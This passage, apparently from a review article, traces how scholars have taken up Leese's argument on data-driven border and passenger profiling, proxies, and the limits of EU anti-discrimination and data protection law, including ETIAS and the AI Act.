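A second profiling system, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), exists in law but is not yet operating. It will require visitors who need no visa, such as Britons and Americans, to apply for permission before they travel. Under the ETIAS Regulation of 2018, an algorithm will compare each application with risk indicators that combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The regulation forbids indicators based on ethnicity, race or religion, but Brouwer notes that other data can correlate with these. Kuşkonmaz writes that when three researchers asked for details of the indicators, only the EU border agency Frontex replied, and it denied that the system was artificial intelligence. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported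 in August that the EU had postponed the launch indefinitely. Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, traces the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the EU's register of border crossings by non-EU visitors. By mid-October the EU had still set no date, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, thought a launch in 2026 unlikely.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes some artificial intelligence for policing and border control as high-risk, including systems that profile people in criminal investigations. Suppliers and users of such systems must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the Act as adopted, these duties start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The 2024 text gives AI components of ETIAS and other large EU border databases until the end of 2030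 to comply if they are in service before 2 August 2027. The Act's definition of artificial intelligence excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A points rule that officers drew up from experience would therefore fall outside the Act, while a program that infers patterns from old bookings could fall within it.

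## How have security, surveillance and algorithmic fairness researchers used the argument?

Later authors have mostly taken single points from Leese's article. Security scholars took up his idea of a norm that changes with the data. Two Oxford researchers cited him on why deleting a forbidden variable doesn't remove its influence, and two scholars who draw on surveillance studies based their concept of "emergent discrimination" on his idea of non-representational categories. Other researchers worked on the same problems without citing him, and some of their conclusions count against his.

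### The moving norm in security studies

Orrù (2022), in *The European PNR Directive as an instance of pre-emptive, risk-based algorithmic security*, cites Leese twice. She credits him with showing that profiling undermines safeguards against discrimination, as well as proportionality, purpose limitation and accountability, but doesn't examine that claim further. She makes more use of the "mobile norm", a term Leese borrowed from Amoore.

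Orrù describes an invented passenger who buys a ticket at short notice, pays in cash and checks in 30 kg of luggage for a three-day trip. She based the example on risk indicators that had become public in German court cases. Everything this passenger does is legal, and it looks suspicious only because other people behave differently. If most travellers on a route pay in cash, cash payment can't help the police choose whom to check. A passenger's score therefore depends on what everyone else does, and Orrù points out that this is true even when officers write the criteria by hand. Traditional and data-driven profiling differ less on this point than Leese thought.

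She also identifies a harm that Leese, who concentrated on discrimination, hardly discussed. People can find out in advance what criminal law forbids, so they can avoid punishment. Risk criteria are secret and pick out lawful behaviour, so travellers can't know how to avoid suspicion. They can't rely on behaving normally either, because they don't know what is normal on their route. This harm affects passengers of every ethnicity and religion alike, and a ban on discrimination would not prevent it.

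Orrù wants independent auditors who work continuously and can issue binding recommendations. They could use reverse engineering. Leese objects that its results soon go out of date, but this matters much less when audits are continuous. She still thinks audits would not remove the threat to people's autonomy. Her article came out before the Court of Justice's 2022 ruling, which should protect travellers whose habits are merely unusual but leaves the criteria secret.

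### From black boxes to daily work

*Securing with algorithms* (Amoore and Raley, 2017) introduced a special issue of *Security Dialogue*, the journal that had published Leese's article, but did not cite him. It describes a shift much like the one he describes. The data-mining programs of 2001 mostly looked for patterns that could yield rules for detecting later events. Newer machine-learning systems start without fixed criteria for a threat and generate both the criteria and the suspects from the data.

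Amoore and Raley disagree with Leese about what people contribute to algorithmic decisions. They argue that an algorithm contains many earlier human decisions, such as which examples to train it on, where to set the threshold and how to test it before use. Like Leese, they doubt that a human reviewer makes such a system safe. But Leese thought that the software took the decision away from the reviewer, while they think that human and machine decisions were never separate. They also write that algorithmic systems "are in fact not inscrutable", although they accept that an analyst can't meaningfully follow how a program picks someone out. These statements are compatible because a court might get no explanation of one passenger's score and still find out who chose the threshold, and why.

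Aradau and Blanke (2015) were early to dispute that any of this was new, in *The (Big) Data-security assemblage*, which also doesn't cite Leese. Writing about the American and British mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, they complained that critics of the intelligence agencies had accepted the agencies' own talk of a data revolution. They argued that the methods were mostly old and well known, and that the agencies were unlikely to be far ahead of universities and companies.

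They use a textbook example to show what goes wrong when the police collect everything. Suppose the police track a billion people for 1,000 days and suspect any two people who stay at the same hotel on the same day at least twice. The textbook assumes that everyone spends one day in 100 at one of 100,000 hotels, chosen at random. The chance that two particular people are at the same hotel on a particular day is then 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100,000, or one in a billion. For two particular days, it is one in a billion billion. But a billion people form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, and 1,000 days form about 500,000 pairs of days, so about 250,000 pairs of people look suspicious through coincidence alone.

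This quantifies Leese's warning that a data-driven category may mean nothing. It also suggests that the police have to narrow the search before they can use such methods. According to Aradau and Blanke, analysts have to decide which features matter, such as whether a suspect called a certain phone number, and the programs are better at supporting an existing suspicion than at finding new suspects. Leese later found something similar in interviews with passenger units. The 2015 article is partly out of date, because it quotes researchers who described machine learning as adjusting the weights of features that people had designed, whereas many current systems learn most of their features themselves. People still choose the training data and decide what the results are used for.

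In *Governing others*, Aradau and Blanke (2017) argued that security agencies increasingly look for anomalies, such as a data point far from all the others, a sudden spike in activity or an unusual position in a network of contacts. This adds to the difficulty Leese described, because an anomaly may be a single person, and a court can't find indirect discrimination without a group to compare. Leese's non-representational category contains several people, so somebody could in principle compare them with everyone else.

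In 2015 Aradau and Blanke called for research on the routine work of security analysts. Hall's *Decisions at the data border* (2017) reported fieldwork among data processors at a European targeting centre, and Leese also turned to empirical research. With Mareile Kaufmann and Simon Egbert he published *Predictive policing and the politics of patterns* (2019), about software that helps the police forecast crime. In 2014 Leese had treated pattern-finding as a single way of thinking, opposed to the law's. The 2019 article distinguishes four styles of finding patterns in crime data, each with its own assumptions about crime. For example, a program may start from the theory that burglars return to streets where they have just succeeded, which critics can dispute. Another may search many variables for anything that predicts a burglary, which may leave critics no theory to dispute.

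### Why deleting a variable is not enough

Goodman and Flaxman's *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016) examines the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law since 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, and forbids basing them on sensitive data, such as data revealing ethnicity, religion or health, unless certain exceptions and safeguards apply. Goodman and Flaxman cite Leese and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt for the point that removing a variable from a model doesn't make its predictions independent of that variable.

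Leese's own argument was slightly different. He wrote that restrictions on variables fail against data-driven profiling because algorithms produce arbitrary categories in place of real communities. Goodman and Flaxman worry that algorithms will still identify real communities through proxies. For example, if a lender deletes ethnicity from its records but keeps the postcode, and ethnic minorities live mostly in certain districts, the model may still reject them more often.

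They conclude that the rule on sensitive data fails on either reading. On a narrow reading, it covers only data that are explicitly sensitive, so the lender may keep using postcodes and the rule achieves little. On a broad reading, it also covers every variable that correlates with sensitive data. The lender would then have to delete the postcode, which also carries legitimate information about who repays loans, and a model without any such variables might be almost useless. Finding every such variable may also be impossible. Consultants from Deloitte, for example, told a conference of actuaries that they could use people's shopping history and thousands of other sources to predict their health about as accurately as a medical examination.

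Goodman and Flaxman add another problem, which they call uncertainty bias, that deleting variables doesn't address. In their simulation, a cautious lender has data on 500 people, and everyone, white or not, has a 95% chance of repaying. The lender approves a loan only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true repayment rate, is above 90%. Suppose 450 of the 500 are white. By the usual formula for the kind of model they used, the interval runs from about 93% to 97% for white applicants and from about 84% to 99% for the other 50. The lender therefore approves every white applicant and refuses everyone else, although both groups are equally likely to repay. In the simulation, this happened whenever non-white people made up less than 30% of the population.

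Leese had written that data-driven profiling can discriminate even when the system works normally, and the cautious lender is a clear example. The law on indirect discrimination can handle this case easily, because anyone who counts the approvals can see the disadvantage. Counting results also offers a way out of the dilemma, because the lender can keep the postcode as long as somebody checks how the model affects each group and the lender can justify any disadvantage. Goodman and Flaxman thought it premature to give up on anti-discrimination measures. They pointed to techniques for finding and correcting bias in algorithms, and hoped that algorithms could become fairer and more transparent than human decision-makers.

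The Court of Justice has since moved towards the broad reading. In August 2022 it held that publishing the name of someone's spouse or partner can involve sensitive data, because the name may indirectly reveal sexual orientation. A postcode that only makes a certain ethnicity more likely is a harder case. The GDPR doesn't govern police work such as passenger screening, but a parallel EU directive of 2016 does. It prohibits profiling that "results in discrimination" on the basis of sensitive data, wording that focuses on the results of profiling rather than the variables used.

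### How far can courts stretch the existing law?

Proxies raise a further problem when they harm people outside the protected group. In 2002 the communication scholars Anthony Danna and Oscar Gandy discussed a case like that of a white woman who is refused a mortgage because she lives in a mostly black neighbourhood. They argued that she suffers because of her neighbours' race but belongs to no protected group herself. EU law can help her more than their argument suggests. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled on a complaint from a shopkeeper in a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, where the electricity company had hung the meters six to seven metres above the ground. The Court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination even if she was not Roma, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours.

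Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth go further in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), arguing that lawyers too readily assume that biased algorithms discriminate only indirectly. In a British case decided in 1990, a council let pensioners swim free. The pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found direct sex discrimination, although the council's rule didn't mention sex and nobody had meant to harm men. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that uses a perfect stand-in for a protected ground discriminates directly, and the police or a company using it would usually have no chance to justify it.

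This weakens Leese's claim that the law depends on causes and so can't deal with correlations. The man at the swimming pool didn't have to prove what the council was thinking. But the reasoning works best when the proxy matches the protected group exactly, which postcodes rarely do, so most proxies will still fall under indirect discrimination.

The problem was still under discussion in 2026. Ljungholm contrasts classical anti-discrimination law, which requires different treatment because of a protected characteristic, with algorithms that discriminate through postcodes or browsing history. The contrast holds mainly for direct discrimination. *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a blog post on EU equality law, lists four gaps and difficulties in the law and raises particular concern about machine-learning algorithms that "autonomously evolve". This concern is close to Leese's worry about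 changing profiles, but the post cites it as a reason for strong safeguards across the EU.

Discrimination can depend on a combination of characteristics. The legal scholar Raphaële Xenidis gives the example of face recognition that performs much worse on black women's faces than on white men's. A test that looked only at women, or only at black people, could understate the problem. In *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination* (2020), she argues that courts could deal with much of this by reinterpreting existing law, including by no longer examining each ground of discrimination separately. The Court of Justice had refused to take a combined approach in 2016. An Irish university's pension scheme paid a pension to a surviving partner only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the employee turned 60. A gay employee could not meet this condition because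 Irish law didn't recognise civil partnerships until he was over 60. The Court found no discrimination by age, by sexual orientation or by the two together. Xenidis gives reasons to think that the legal "failure" Leese describes is partly a matter of interpretation, but judges would have to accept a new interpretation to correct it.

### "Emergent discrimination"

Mann and Matzner's *Challenging Algorithmic Profiling* (2020) makes the fullest use of Leese's article. Leese had relied on Matzner's earlier work for the idea that people must trust systems they can't check. Mann and Matzner agree with Leese that data protection law offers little help, because a company can build a profile from other people's data, or from anonymised data, and apply it to someone who never supplied any. They find anti-discrimination law more promising because it deals with outcomes. But they accept Leese's view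 that somebody sorted into a non-representational category is "likely to not even notice", and they doubt that the present law covers such categories.

They call the resulting harm emergent discrimination. In their example, an algorithm systematically disadvantages people with a certain combination of browsing history, make of computer and favourite bands. This combination does not correspond to any protected ground and cannot be understood as a mixture of several.

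Mann and Matzner argue that accuracy alone can't settle whether a system discriminates, because the principle behind anti-discrimination law was never just to prevent mistakes. Even where a difference between groups is real, society may decide not to treat people differently because of it. For example, a legislature could forbid an insurer to charge women more even if their healthcare did cost more on average. This answers the possible objection that a system that works well detects real differences between people, so anyone it misjudges is the victim of an individual mistake rather than discrimination.

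But the reply leaves open which accurate distinctions to forbid. A bank also sorts people when it refuses those who have missed many payments, and few would call that discrimination. Mann and Matzner suggest looking at power and at the social position of the people in the new category. If the same travellers keep facing extra checks, for instance, they lose time, and the authorities also make their identity as travellers suspicious. This approach works for lasting categories but less well for the kind that Leese found most troubling, which may disappear before anyone in it has been treated as a suspect twice.

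Mann and Matzner's remedies draw on intersectional analysis, which the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw developed to explain why the discrimination that black women face is more than racism and sexism added together. Crenshaw showed that such discrimination is hard to prove statistically, because the groups are small and the data often missing. Mann and Matzner expect proof to be even harder for emergent groups, and warn that fair treatment of most members of a group doesn't rule out discrimination against some of them. They want equality bodies to watch for new patterns themselves, and they want anyone to be able to challenge an algorithm's decision, whatever their group. They also call for attention to migrants and others whom border systems affect heavily and existing law often overlooks. New legislation could specify which data profiling may use and which powers it may support.

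For the legal basis, they point to open-ended grounds such as "other status" in Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which give courts some room. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted place of residence as a status, for example. But it normally asks for an identifiable characteristic, and a person can't identify one if the police or a company won't say how the algorithm grouped people. Even if the person can identify it, the state may justify the difference in treatment. The right to challenge a decision regardless of group would help more directly.

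In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), Sandra Wachter tries to bring the groups that algorithms create within anti-discrimination law. Her examples include dog owners and "sad teens", groups that no equality law lists. She concedes that they differ from the traditional protected groups. One common reason for protecting people from discrimination by sex or ethnicity is that they can't change these characteristics, and Wachter argues that an algorithmic group can be just as hard to escape in practice. People who don't know that the group exists, or how the algorithm defines it, can do nothing to leave it, and if the definition keeps changing, what they learn about it may soon be out of date.

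Leese argued that the law fails because of opacity and constant change, which Wachter treats as reasons to extend it. Under her theory, the hundred passengers who shared only a booking date and a seat could argue that they deserve protection. Courts would still have to decide when a group people can't escape suffers enough harm to qualify, since spam filters and fraud checks also sort people in ways they can't see.
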